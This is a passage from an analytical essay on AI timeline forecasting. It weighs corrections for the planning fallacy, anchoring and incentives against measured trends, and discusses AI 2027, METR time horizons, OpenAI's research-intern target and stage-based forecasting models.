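Individual measures also varied widely around the average. In the February grading, time horizons were almost exactly on pace once the group had corrected a mistake in its original graph, and OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% mostly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction, while AI's uplift to software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. The AI Futures Project explained that it had mostly lowered its estimate of the uplift at the start. By September 2026 revenue was far ahead. The scenario had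 predicted that the largest company would be earning $38 billion a year by then, and Anthropic was earning at an annual rate of about $65 billion.

In November 2026, METR published its assessment of Anthropic, and Lifland and colleagues revised their estimates again. They estimated that AI was speeding up progress at the company by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by that date. The new estimate put actual progress about five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, so a stretch that took about 24 months in the scenario had taken about 19, an underrun of about 20%. This measure is closely related to the one that had lagged furthest behind in February.

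All of them now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely in 2027, though in August Lifland had not expected the less demanding automated coder until January 2030. Their simpler extrapolations of different trends gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AGI, as they define it, would arrive before 2028.

The new dates are too recent to judge, and they rest heavily on one report about one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that earlier dates were right but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. Mowshowitz would still be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028, unless there were a deliberate slowdown.

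The size of these swings is a reason for caution about applying a software correction. In August, adding 30% to Kokotajlo's wait for an automated coder would have made the date between four and five months later. New evidence then moved Lifland's expectations by at least two years in the opposite direction.

### Whether the forecast is about a trend or a project

The argument for correcting the forecasts is that someone still has to build an automated researcher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that human researchers choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. Building AI systems that can do all this will take much more work than getting high test scores, though companies have huge incentives to do it. When asked about the bottlenecks, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy answered, "Actually making it work."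 FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that worked on the *AI 2027* timelines, quoted him and expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long as the AI Futures forecasters did.

Many AI forecasts, however, extend a trend that researchers have measured over several years, rather than starting from a plan. Past delays are already included in that trend. The measured doubling rate of time horizons, for example, reflects failed training runs, late chips and promising ideas that came to nothing.

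Suppose a forecaster thinks an automated coder needs a time horizon 64 times as long as today's. That is six doublings, or 24 months at four months each. Adding 30% for delays gives 31 months, which is the same as assuming a doubling every 5.2 months. If recent doublings took four months, delays included, adding the extra seven months counts the same delays twice. The trend could still slow down, but the forecaster would need some other reason to expect it.

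Forecasters have also struggled to outperform simple rules. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that, in a large tournament on existential risks, individual forecasters did no better than a rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. This was partly because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. AI changes quickly, so the no-change rule would have done badly on most of the questions Todd scored.

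The trend argument is limited because the trend shows how fast time horizons are growing, but not how long a horizon an automated coder needs. Kokotajlo lowered that requirement from three years of work to one, which removed about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate. Neither figure was based on data. Forecasters also have to choose which part of the trend to extend, as the panel's time-horizon forecast shows.

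The other argument against a correction is that outsiders have less reason to be optimistic. A forecaster at a nonprofit, for example, has not promised anyone an automated coder by a certain date. Lifland's early forecasts show how correcting for other people's optimism can go wrong. In 2021 Lifland assumed that people interested in AI and AI safety tended to expect AGI too soon, and gave a median of 2060. A year later Lifland wrote that the crowd's forecasts and Lifland's own had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, and moved the median to 2050, then much earlier in later forecasts.

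Outsiders' forecasts can still depend partly on the builders' views. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave some weight to company researchers who kept saying that automated research was coming soon. If those researchers are too optimistic about their own work, some of their optimism ends up in the outside forecast.

A forecaster could use past AI forecasts instead of software estimates as the reference class, but the direction of the error then depends on the period. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted in 1958 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer did not beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. From 2024 to 2026, AI instead advanced faster than forecast, but that period covers only three years.

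### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the best-known case of good demonstrations followed by a long wait. In 2005 five driverless vehicles finished a 132-mile desert race run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Two years later six completed a course through mock city streets with other traffic.

In September 2012, Google co-founder Sergey Brin said that ordinary people would be able to use self-driving cars within five years. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service without safety drivers to the general public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020. That took eight years instead of five, a 60% overrun even if service in one city counts. Elon Musk's forecasts were further off. He said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in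 2020. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in each.

At the end of 2025, Waymo had about 2,500 cars in five American metropolitan areas. The United States has more than 280 million registered vehicles, so Waymo's share was about one in 100,000. The service has kept growing in 2026, but people still do nearly all the driving.

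Brin and Musk were both forecasting their own companies' projects, so the planning fallacy is one explanation. Another is that most driving is easy, but a driverless car also has to handle rare, difficult situations. The definition of an automated coder sets a similar requirement. A company that gave up its human programmers would need AI to do the unusual jobs as well as the routine ones. If AI handled only 95% of the work, the company might still need its programmers.

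There are also good reasons to expect AI research to be automated faster than driving was. A mistake in code seldom kills anyone, and programmers can often catch it with a test before it does any harm. An AI company doesn't need permission from each city, and once it has a working system, it can run thousands of copies without building thousands of cars. Self-driving cars are therefore a better guide to how long AI will take to replace workers across the economy than to when one AI company could do without its programmers.

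### Passing tests and replacing people

Most of the forecasts that were too slow concerned test scores, mathematics or revenue, none of which requires a company to operate without human workers. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and they were right.

The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, had scored five well-known predictions by September 2026. Only one came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses included predictions that radiologists would become obsolete, that AI would be writing 90% of code by 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most attention-grabbing predictions and five is a tiny sample, so the score means little, but the correct prediction was about a test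 and most of the wrong ones were about work.

Researchers give much earlier dates for AI being able to do every task than for it being able to do every job. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a survey of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap is hard to defend. At least some of it must come from how the questions were worded. Forecasters who switch from "can do the task" to "can replace the worker" may be adding decades without a clear reason.

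Some of the gap between tests and work is real, and researchers have begun to measure it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected a factor of only four, so that forecast was also too low. But on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies, time horizons seem to be two or three times shorter than on METR's. If time horizons double every four months, that difference amounts to a delay of four to six months, far shorter than the delay with self-driving cars. The estimate does not cover work that nobody has written down as a task, such as noticing that a project is no longer worth doing.

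In early 2026, Cotra raised the year-end guess for AI time horizons from 24 hours to over 100 hours. Cotra still put the chance that AI would fully automate AI research that year at about 10%, because AI still seemed worse than people at research judgment and creativity.

The same separation helps when correcting a forecast. Suppose a trend suggests that AI will pass the hardest coding tests in 12 months, and a forecaster guesses that a company will then need ten more months to make the system dependable enough to do without programmers. Only the ten months resemble a software estimate, because the first 12 come from a measured trend. Adding 30% to the ten months alone gives a total of 25 months, while adding it to the whole forecast gives almost 29.

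Even those ten months differ in one way from the projects in the software surveys, because a partly finished AI researcher makes its own programmers faster as it nears completion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is very uncertain, but if it does, the last part of the work could take less time than a forecaster would guess from the earlier parts.

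## Looking for optimism, anchors and incentives

A guess that a company will need ten months to turn a strong coding system into a dependable one could be too short or too long, for several reasons. People tend to be too optimistic about their own work but can be too pessimistic about other people's. A number they have just read can pull their estimate up or down, and some people gain from naming an early or a late date. The right correction depends on which of these affected the guess.

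### Experiments on the planning fallacy

Kahneman and Tversky named the planning fallacy but reported no experiment of their own on it. Their evidence included an older study of engineers who had underestimated how long power station repairs would take. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) tested the idea in five studies of university students.

In one study, 37 psychology students predicted when they would hand in their honors theses. Four had still not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had predicted 34 days on average and took 55.5, an overrun of 64%. The students had also given a date on the assumption that everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half met even that date. Their predictions were still informative, since students who gave later dates generally finished later (the correlation was 0.77).

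With shorter tasks, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle, the students were about as optimistic. On average they were 74% sure of finishing their school projects by the date they gave, but only 37% did. Telling some of them in advance that the study was about accuracy made no difference, so the students were probably not just trying to look good. When another group thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 7% about past projects and 3% about what might go wrong.

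Reminding people of past projects did little to reduce their optimism. In the fourth study, students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. Those who got no reminder predicted they would finish in 5.5 days and took 6.8. Those who first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished were almost as optimistic. A third group also worked out when they would finish this assignment if they behaved as usual, and described how that could happen. They predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0.

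That exercise removed the bias but did not make individual predictions more accurate. Predictions in the third group were still off by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 for students who got no reminder, because some were now too late instead of too early. The RAND researchers' single multiplier for aircraft and missiles had the same weakness.

In the last study, other students predicted when the unreminded group would finish. These observers knew each student's deadline and own prediction. Some also read the student's plans, an account of how past assignments had gone, or both. The observers predicted 8.5 days on average, which overestimated the time by more than the students had underestimated it. About half of them mentioned the student's past record, which almost none of the students had done, but their predictions were no more accurate.

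Recent AI forecasts show a similar pattern, with company leaders mostly too early and most outsiders too late. A one-hour assignment is poor evidence for splitting the difference in forecasts of AI research, even though the average of the students' 5.5 days and the observers' 8.5 days is 7.0, very close to the result. A more cautious conclusion is that a company's forecast of its own work should be corrected for the planning fallacy. Outsiders need that correction only if they rely on the company's views, but they may do so more than they realize, since the observers' predictions rose and fell with those of the students they were judging.

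### Misremembering past tasks

Roy, Christenfeld and McKenzie (2005) proposed instead that people do use their experience but remember past tasks as shorter than they were. In *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2007) found similar errors in estimates of past and future tasks. People did not underestimate tasks that were new to them, presumably because they had no faulty memory to rely on. In *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, Roy and Christenfeld (2008) report that people overestimated tasks of less than two minutes and underestimated longer ones, up to 15 minutes, both in memory and in prediction.

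If people mispredict how long a task will take because they misremember how long it took before, accurate records should help. In *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008) told people how long a task had actually taken them or others before asking for a prediction. Accuracy improved in all three experiments. This was a better result than that of the recall exercise with the computer tutorial, which relied on students' memories and only removed the bias.

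Both explanations could be right. The result for new tasks is hard to apply to large projects, because students badly underestimated how long their honors theses would take, and those were also new to them. It would be a stretch to conclude that, because nobody has built an automated AI researcher, people will estimate the work of building one well.

Memory matters less when a forecast extends a measured trend. METR's time horizons are on record, so nobody has to recall how good the 2024 models were. But a research manager who says the last training project took three months is relying on memory, and the company's logs could show whether it took five.

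### Anchors in the project description

An anchor is a number that influences an estimate even when it should not. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 65 articles and found that researchers had studied anchoring more than any other bias but had done little work on preventing such errors.

Anchoring effects in the laboratory are very large. *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) describes an experiment at a seminar for software professionals. One group read that the customer thought 1,000 hours was reasonable for a system, and another group read 50 hours. Both groups read that the customer knew very little about the work and that they should ignore the figure. The 1,000-hour group's estimates averaged 555 hours and the 50-hour group's averaged 99, compared with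 456 for a group that saw no figure. Most of the professionals said the number had not affected them at all.

People at a seminar have little time and nothing at stake, so Jørgensen and Grimstad ran a more realistic test. They paid 46 companies in Eastern Europe and Asia about $1,500 each to estimate the same five projects, without telling them it was an experiment. For some projects, a randomly chosen half of the companies got an altered specification.

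| Change to the specification | Median estimate with the change | Median estimate without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same text on 3 pages instead of 12 | 295 hours | 330 hours | −11% |
| Mention of a $10,000 budget, worth about 100 hours | 724 hours | 956 hours | −24% |
| Mention of a three-week development period | 142 hours | 214 hours | −34% |

*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates* (Jørgensen and Grimstad, 2011) reports that only the short development period had a large, statistically significant effect. That effect was also the only one almost as strong as in the laboratory. It makes little sense as a response to the facts, because a rushed project should, if anything, take more effort. Aranda (2011), who reviewed the paper, notes that most of the other effects were much weaker than in earlier laboratory studies, including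 Aranda's own.

The estimates also differed between companies by far more than the anchors shifted them. For the project with the three-week period, they ranged from 17 to 1,160 hours.

In *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, Jørgensen and Grimstad conclude that professionals are fairly good at ignoring information irrelevant to the project, but that relevant information can still mislead them badly. A launch date is relevant to a project but is not evidence of how much work it requires, so a company's announced date is the anchor to worry about in AI forecasts. Adding a safety margin does not remove the anchor's effect. Kahneman and Tversky warned that people who add time for slippage usually stay too close to the number they started from.

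Anchors can also make estimates too high. Gren and Berntsson Svensson (2021), in *Is it Possible to Disregard Obsolete Requirements?*, studied how estimates change when a list of features includes some that won't be built. Students estimated 4.4 weeks for four features and 5.9 weeks for five. Others, who saw all five with a note to leave out the last one, estimated 9.4 weeks, when their answer should also have been about 4.4.

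The effect was smaller among professionals but persisted. At two telecommunications companies, staff estimated 4.6 weeks for eight features, or 8.3 weeks if the list also contained two more that they were told to exclude. Their colleagues later built the eight in 3.5 weeks. The researchers then asked five teams to estimate their own work for the next two or three weeks. Each team's average estimate was within about 3% of the actual effort when the list contained only real work, but 10 to 40% too high when it included dropped features.

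An error of 3% is much smaller than the usual 30% overrun. This suggests that people can estimate familiar work well when they will do it themselves within weeks, and that large overruns come from longer or less familiar projects.

AI forecasters have also dropped requirements, such as the 30-fold speed required of the superhuman coder. A forecaster who remembers that requirement may unconsciously set too high a standard for the automated coder and predict too late a date. This is speculation, but it is a reason to state the current definition without the old one beside it.

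Jørgensen and Grimstad argue in *Avoiding Irrelevant and Misleading Information When Estimating Development Effort* that the best protection against a misleading number is not to see it. Most people who follow AI can't avoid hearing other people's forecast dates, but they can still write down their own before looking up the latest ones. Some programming teams do much the same by having each member choose an estimate before anyone reveals theirs.

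### Low bids and commitments

Overruns can occur even if estimators are right on average, because customers tend to hire whoever gives the lowest estimate. For the largest of Jørgensen and Grimstad's five projects, the estimates ran from 240 to 3,371 hours, with a median of 895. The companies were not bidding for the work. If they had been, and the customer had chosen the lowest bid for a job that took 895 hours, the overrun would have been 273%, even though half the companies had estimated at least that much.

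*Buying time in software development* (Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2021) repeats the story of a software manager whose company won contracts only when it had been too optimistic about the work. This is known as the winner's curse, and it gets worse with more bidders and more disagreement among them.

Similar selection affects AI forecasts. A striking date gets more attention than a dull one, and people who expect AI soon are probably more likely to work on it. A reader who remembers one forecast out of fifty has reason to check the other forty-nine.

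Estimates also change when someone has to promise a result. Matsubara and colleagues spent about 152 hours at a Brazilian software company, watching teams make estimates. In one meeting, the estimates for the parts of a task added up to nine days, and the team leader was unsure about defending that total to the customer. A tester then cut the testing estimate from four days to three, although nobody had learned anything new about the work, and the leader said eight days was defensible.

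Developers and team leaders inflated other estimates. One developer who expected a job to take a day would say three, and team leaders added more days without telling the developers. Some padded the estimate for an easy task to gain time for a hard one that the customer expected quickly. Customers ignored the uncertainty, and took a leader's "around fifteen days" to mean exactly fifteen.

### OpenAI's two targets

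Two dates from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, also came to sound more certain than when they were first given. In an October 2025 livestream, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. A news report at the time, Bellan (2025), already replaced "plausible" with "will" in its headline, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*.

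On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first target. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research organization was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Agents were succeeding more often at the tasks researchers gave them, but someone had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. People still set the research priorities and decided which results to pursue.

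Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 days measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The interventions do not count against the claim, because the definition allows for human direction, but they show that a research intern is a much less demanding milestone than an automated coder.

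OpenAI qualified its announcement with the phrase "according to our measurements". Three weeks later, Altman told an audience of developers, "We now have an AI research intern" (Constantin, 2026).

Even so, OpenAI named a target month most of a year in advance and reported meeting its goal that month. By that account, a forecaster who had added 30% to the wait would have predicted too late a date. One success, judged by the company itself, is weak evidence, but it counts against assuming that every company date will slip.

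OpenAI's target may never have been a forecast. "Plausible" could mean a 30% chance or a 70% chance, and "intern-level" is open to interpretation. A company can also act to meet its own target. Altman said that the two goals had been the core thrust of OpenAI's research program, so the dates partly reflect how it planned to use its staff and computers. Deadlines do affect when people finish. Among the students with outside deadlines in Buehler and colleagues' second study, the correlation between deadline and completion date was 0.82. But a team can also meet a deadline by delivering less, which is easy when the milestone is vague.

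The March 2028 target has the same weaknesses. OpenAI now describes the automated AI researcher as a system that works under human supervision, so the company could reach the target while still needing its human researchers. The AI Futures Project requires more of a superhuman AI researcher, which its forecasters expect in 2027. OpenAI's date for the easier milestone is therefore later than the outside forecasters' date for the harder one, which is the reverse of what the planning fallacy predicts. OpenAI may have chosen a date it could defend, or the outside forecasters may have moved their forecast too far in November. In either case, adding a standard overrun to March 2028 would be hard to justify.

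OpenAI's target is best treated as evidence about its plans. It would count as a forecast if the company attached a probability and a test that others could apply.

### Incentives in both directions

Altman announced the targets on the day OpenAI completed a restructuring that gave it new ways to raise money, as Bellan reported. An early date can help a company attract investors and staff, but the timing does not show that Altman doubted the dates. Companies sometimes have reasons to name late dates too. A late target is easier to beat, and a company that wants to avoid new rules may prefer not to sound close to automating its own research.

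People who warn about AI have a reason to give early dates, because a danger two years away gets more attention than one 20 years away. But they lose credibility if the date passes and nothing has happened. Many readers took *AI 2027* as a warning, yet Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their dates later in the months after publishing it. Keeping the earlier dates would have served a campaign better, so the change is some evidence that they were reporting what they believed.

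Sceptics have reputations to protect as well. Someone who has argued for years that current methods will fail has a reason to predict a distant date for the next milestone, or to redefine the milestone once AI reaches it. That might explain why Gary Marcus dismissed Eric Schmidt's forecast, but most forecasters with no public position to defend also expected slower progress in mathematics than occurred.

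A forecaster's motive indicates which direction to adjust a forecast, but not by how much. Comparing public and private dates can help separate strategic forecasts from sincere ones. Someone who names an early date for effect will probably give a later one in private or when asked to bet on it. Sincere optimism is harder to shift. The students who knew that the researchers would check their predictions were just as optimistic. If the private date matches the public one, the planning fallacy is a more likely cause of the early date than salesmanship.

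### Questions for a forecaster

These questions can help a reader judge a forecast from a company, a campaigner or a critic:

- Is this your own project? If not, how much of your forecast depends on what the people building it have told you?
- Is the date a target, the most likely date or the date with even odds? What probability do you give it?
- Which earlier projects did you compare this one with, and did you look up how long they took or remember it?
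- Whose dates had you seen before you settled on yours? Would you get the same answer if you started again from the evidence?
- What exactly has to happen for you to be right, and who outside your organization could check it?
- What date would you give if things went badly? If it is only a little later than your main date, what do you think could go wrong?
- Would you give the same date in private, and would you bet on it?
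- What would you lose if the milestone came two years earlier than you said, and what would you lose if it came two years later?

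## Checking a forecast that is built from parts

Forecasters have no earlier automated AI researcher to compare against, but they can still estimate the work piece by piece. This is worth trying because listing the pieces often reminds people of work they had overlooked. Errors tend to arise when forecasters combine the estimates. Adding up the typical lengths of several stages gives a date that is too early, and multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make an outcome look much less likely than it is.

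### Experiments on splitting an estimate

A top-down estimator compares a whole project with earlier ones, while a bottom-up estimator lists the activities, estimates each and adds them up. Jørgensen (*Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, 2004) tested both methods at the Norwegian branch of a large consultancy. Seven teams estimated two of the company's own projects, which had taken 1,340 and 766 hours. The teams knew nothing about the projects beforehand, and each worked top-down on one and bottom-up on the other.

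The bottom-up estimates missed the actual effort by an average of 23% for the larger project and 31% for the smaller one. The top-down estimates missed by 45% and 55%. But the two top-down teams that could remember both a similar project and the effort it had taken did better than the bottom-up averages, with estimates each about 12% off. The other five top-down teams, which had no such comparison, missed by an average of 67%.

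The experiment may make the bottom-up method look more accurate than it is. Both projects were small for the company, and most of the estimates were too high, so a team that forgot some activities would have estimated less and, by luck, come closer to the actual effort. Jørgensen points this out and also cites a master's thesis by Moløkken in which bottom-up estimates were more overoptimistic than top-down ones.

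Connolly and Dean (1997) asked advanced programming students to estimate their own work, both for whole projects and for the subtasks. According to Jørgensen, splitting the work improved accuracy in one of their two experiments and made no difference in the other. It did not reduce overconfidence. *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* reports that almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' ranges, whether or not they had split the work. Jørgensen's teams were also overconfident with both methods. On average, they were 86% sure that the actual effort would fall within their range, but it did so only 43% of the time.

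Unpacking is a milder form of decomposition in which people list the parts of a task but still estimate it as a whole. Kruger and Evans (2004) asked people how many days they would need for their Christmas shopping. Those who first listed everyone they planned to buy for gave longer estimates. *Backward planning*, a paper on predictions of completion time, notes that unpacking reduced optimism in Kruger and Evans's experiments, but tests of such methods have had mixed results overall.

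One reason for the mixed results is that the effect depends on which parts people think about. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, asked 152 students how long they would need to format a document. Students whose question mentioned bold and italics, which are quick to add, gave shorter estimates than students whose question mentioned no parts. Students whose question mentioned special phonetic characters, which are slow to insert, gave the longest estimates.

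The position of the mentioned part mattered too. Another 101 students estimated how long they would need to get ready for a date after jogging. Estimates were longer when the question mentioned the first step, taking off the jogging clothes, than when it mentioned the last, putting on the clothes for the date. Undressing takes about four minutes, too little to explain the difference. Mentioning parts that students would have thought of anyway had no effect. A forecaster who lists mostly easy remaining obstacles could therefore predict an earlier date than someone who made no list.

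The effect of unpacking may also depend on why the outcome is uncertain. A conference poster by Carney (2023) reports that unpacking raised time estimates only when the uncertainty was aleatory, meaning that it came from chance rather than missing knowledge. Much of the uncertainty about automated AI research comes from missing knowledge, so a list of obstacles might lengthen those forecasts less than it lengthens an estimate of shopping time, though a single poster is weak evidence for this.

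Connolly and Dean concluded that the best amount of splitting may depend on the task, the person and how the question is asked. Judging from these studies, splitting seems most useful when people know the parts well but have no close match for the whole. People forecasting automated AI research have no close match for the whole, and they know only some of the parts well. They can measure how fast time horizons grow, for example, but nobody has yet seen how long AI takes to progress from large, well-specified projects to vague ones.

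### Adding stages together

Suppose a project has five stages in a row, each with a median of three months. The length of each stage follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. A stage is then as likely to take more than twice the median as less than half of it. With a standard deviation of 0.8 on the log scale, the 80% range for one stage is 1.1 to 8.4 months. The mean is longer than the median:

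3 × *e*^(0.8² / 2) ≈ 4.1 months.

The five medians add up to 15 months. But if the stages are independent, the median for the whole project is about 19 months and the mean about 21. The project has only about a 28% chance of finishing within 15 months. Delays outweigh savings because a stage can finish at most three months early but can easily run five or more months late.

Adding the most likely values is worse, as it was for the ten repairs. The most likely length of each stage is 1.6 months. These lengths add up to about eight months, but the chance of finishing that soon is about 1%.

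Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen explain in *When 2 + 2 should be 5* that only expected values (means) can safely be added. Adding the ends of ranges gives too wide a range. The five low ends add up to about 5 months and the five high ends to 42, but the real 80% range for the total is about 12 to 32 months, because independent stages seldom all go well or all go badly.

Stages of AI development are unlikely to be independent, because a chip shortage could delay all of them and a better training method could speed them all up. The table shows how the total changes as the stages become more correlated. The last column covers a different plan, in which all five stages start at once and the project ends when the slowest one finishes.

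| Correlation between stages (log scale) | Median total, in a row | Mean total, in a row | 80% range, in a row | Median, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 months | 21 months | 12 to 32 months | 7.4 months |
| 0.7 | 16 months | 21 months | 7 to 40 months | 5 months |
| 1 | 15 months | 21 months | 5 to 42 months | 3 months |

Correlation between stages brings the median total closer to 15 months, the sum of the stage medians, so adding medians produces a smaller error. It leaves the mean unchanged but makes both very short and very long totals more likely. With perfect correlation, the ends of the ranges can be added too, because every stage then falls at the same percentile of its own distribution.

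If all five stages run at once, the plan has even odds of being finished in 7.4 months, when each stage has an 87% chance of being done. The median for each stage is three months, but the chance that five independent stages all finish within that time is one in 32. AI companies usually work on several weaknesses of their models at the same time, so a forecast of their progress would be too late if it added the stage times together and too early if it used the time for a typical stage.

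### Multiplying probabilities

Forecasters can make the opposite error with probabilities. Suppose a sceptic lists seven obstacles to an automated coder and gives AI a 70% chance of overcoming each by the end of 2028. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives 8%. That is correct only if AI has to overcome all seven and overcoming one doesn't make it more likely to overcome the others.

The obstacles are probably not independent. An AI system that can handle a very large codebase can probably handle several connected projects too. The second number in the product should therefore be the chance of overcoming the second obstacle once AI has overcome the first, and so on. If the first chance is 70% and each later one is 95%, the product is 51% instead of 8%.

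A forecast may include obstacles that don't have to be overcome. The superhuman coder had to work 30 times faster than the best engineer, but an automated coder doesn't, so a forecaster who reuses the superhuman coder's list of obstacles includes an unnecessary one. There may also be more than one way to succeed. If a company has two independent approaches that each have a 30% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 51%. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 9%, the chance that both work.

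Even when every step is necessary, a little caution at each one can make the final probability much too low. A forecaster who thinks each of seven steps has a 90% chance but writes 80% to be safe cuts the final probability from 48% to 21%. Estimating the final probability directly, before multiplying, can catch this. If the two answers are far apart, at least one is wrong, and it is worth finding out which.

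Kahneman and Tversky's example of the building with ten possible troubles also depends on the troubles being independent. If a strike causes late deliveries, the chance of at least one trouble is lower than 40%.

### The benchmarks-and-gaps model

The *AI 2027* forecast that Lifland and Jurkovic called "benchmarks and gaps" was built from parts in this way. It started with the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, then added seven gaps between that point and a superhuman coder. Two forecasters from FutureSearch made their own estimates of the same gaps. The table gives the medians, in months of progress at the 2024 rate.

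| Gap | What AI must learn to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Month-long coding tasks, with clear instructions and tests | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | The same in codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several projects that depend on one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
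| Specialization | Do the exact projects that AI companies work on | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Run 30 times as many agents as there are engineers, each 30 times faster | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other gaps | Anything the list left out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The last row adds medians only for comparison. The model's forecast was the median date from many simulated runs. Each run drew a date for RE-Bench and a length for each gap, then added the lengths to that date. The model drew most gaps from lognormal distributions, with a correlation of 0.7 so that a run with one long gap tended to have others.

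This avoids a substantial error. The medians of Lifland's six gaps after the time horizon add up to 24.5 months. With a correlation of 0.7, the total for the gaps has a median of about 30 months and a mean of about 68, because Lifland's ranges are wide. The range for working without tests, for example, is 0.8 to 45 months.

The program then turned months of 2024-rate progress into calendar time. Lifland expected a superhuman coder to make algorithmic progress 8.5 times faster. Since the model attributed half of AI progress to algorithms and half to computing power, overall progress would be almost five times faster by the end. The later gaps therefore took much less calendar time than the table suggests. A final adjustment subtracted about a month because companies have better models in-house than they release.

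The median dates from this method were December 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. All three used the same arithmetic, so almost all of the disagreement came from the guesses they put into it.

Lifland and Jurkovic acknowledged having better data for time horizons and costs than for the other gaps. Lifland's estimate for working without tests shows how rough the others could be. He asked OpenAI's o3-mini model to multiply three ranges: 1 to 18 months, a factor of 2 to 10, and a factor of 0.1 to 0.5. It returned roughly 0.8 to 45 months, with a median of six. If the three were independent lognormal 80% ranges, the answer should have been about 0.7 to 27 months, with a median of 4.2.

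FutureSearch gave longer estimates for every gap except the time horizon. It and Lifland disagreed most about feedback. Lifland thought an AI able to finish very long projects with tests would already have most of the skills for vaguer work. FutureSearch pointed out that AI agents on RE-Bench had checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts. An agent that improves its work by trying things and checking the score could struggle on work that has no score.

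The evidence available at the time favored a longer gap than Jurkovic's three months. On METR's tasks under an hour, AI performance on messier work lagged performance on tidier work by about 15 months, and on longer tasks the lag was seven months. Jurkovic knew these figures but expected AI to close much of the gap while learning to do long projects.

Redwood Research later found that time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy to check than on METR's tasks, which also suggests a large gap. If time horizons double every four months, a 20-fold increase takes about 17 months, close to FutureSearch's 18.3. The comparison is loose because METR's tasks are themselves much tidier than most work at an AI company.

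FutureSearch may have counted some difficulties twice, however. The appendix explains the 18.3 months for feedback and the 14.7 months for other gaps with the same reasons, word for word. This could be a copying mistake. But if the forecasters had the same difficulties in mind both times, their total is too long.

This model generally risks double counting, because companies don't wait to finish one gap before starting on the next. Lifland and Jurkovic dealt with this by making each milestone strictly harder than the last and counting only the extra months between them. That works as long as the forecaster leaves out any progress AI would have made on a gap while the earlier ones were being closed. Lifland did this for the feedback gap by assuming that 50 to 90% of the work would already be done.

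### The critique and the reply

In June 2025 a blogger who writes as titotal published a long critique of both *AI 2027* timeline models. The forecasters replied briefly, then at length in December in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They rejected most of the criticisms but paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. Another critic, Peter Johnson, received the same amount.

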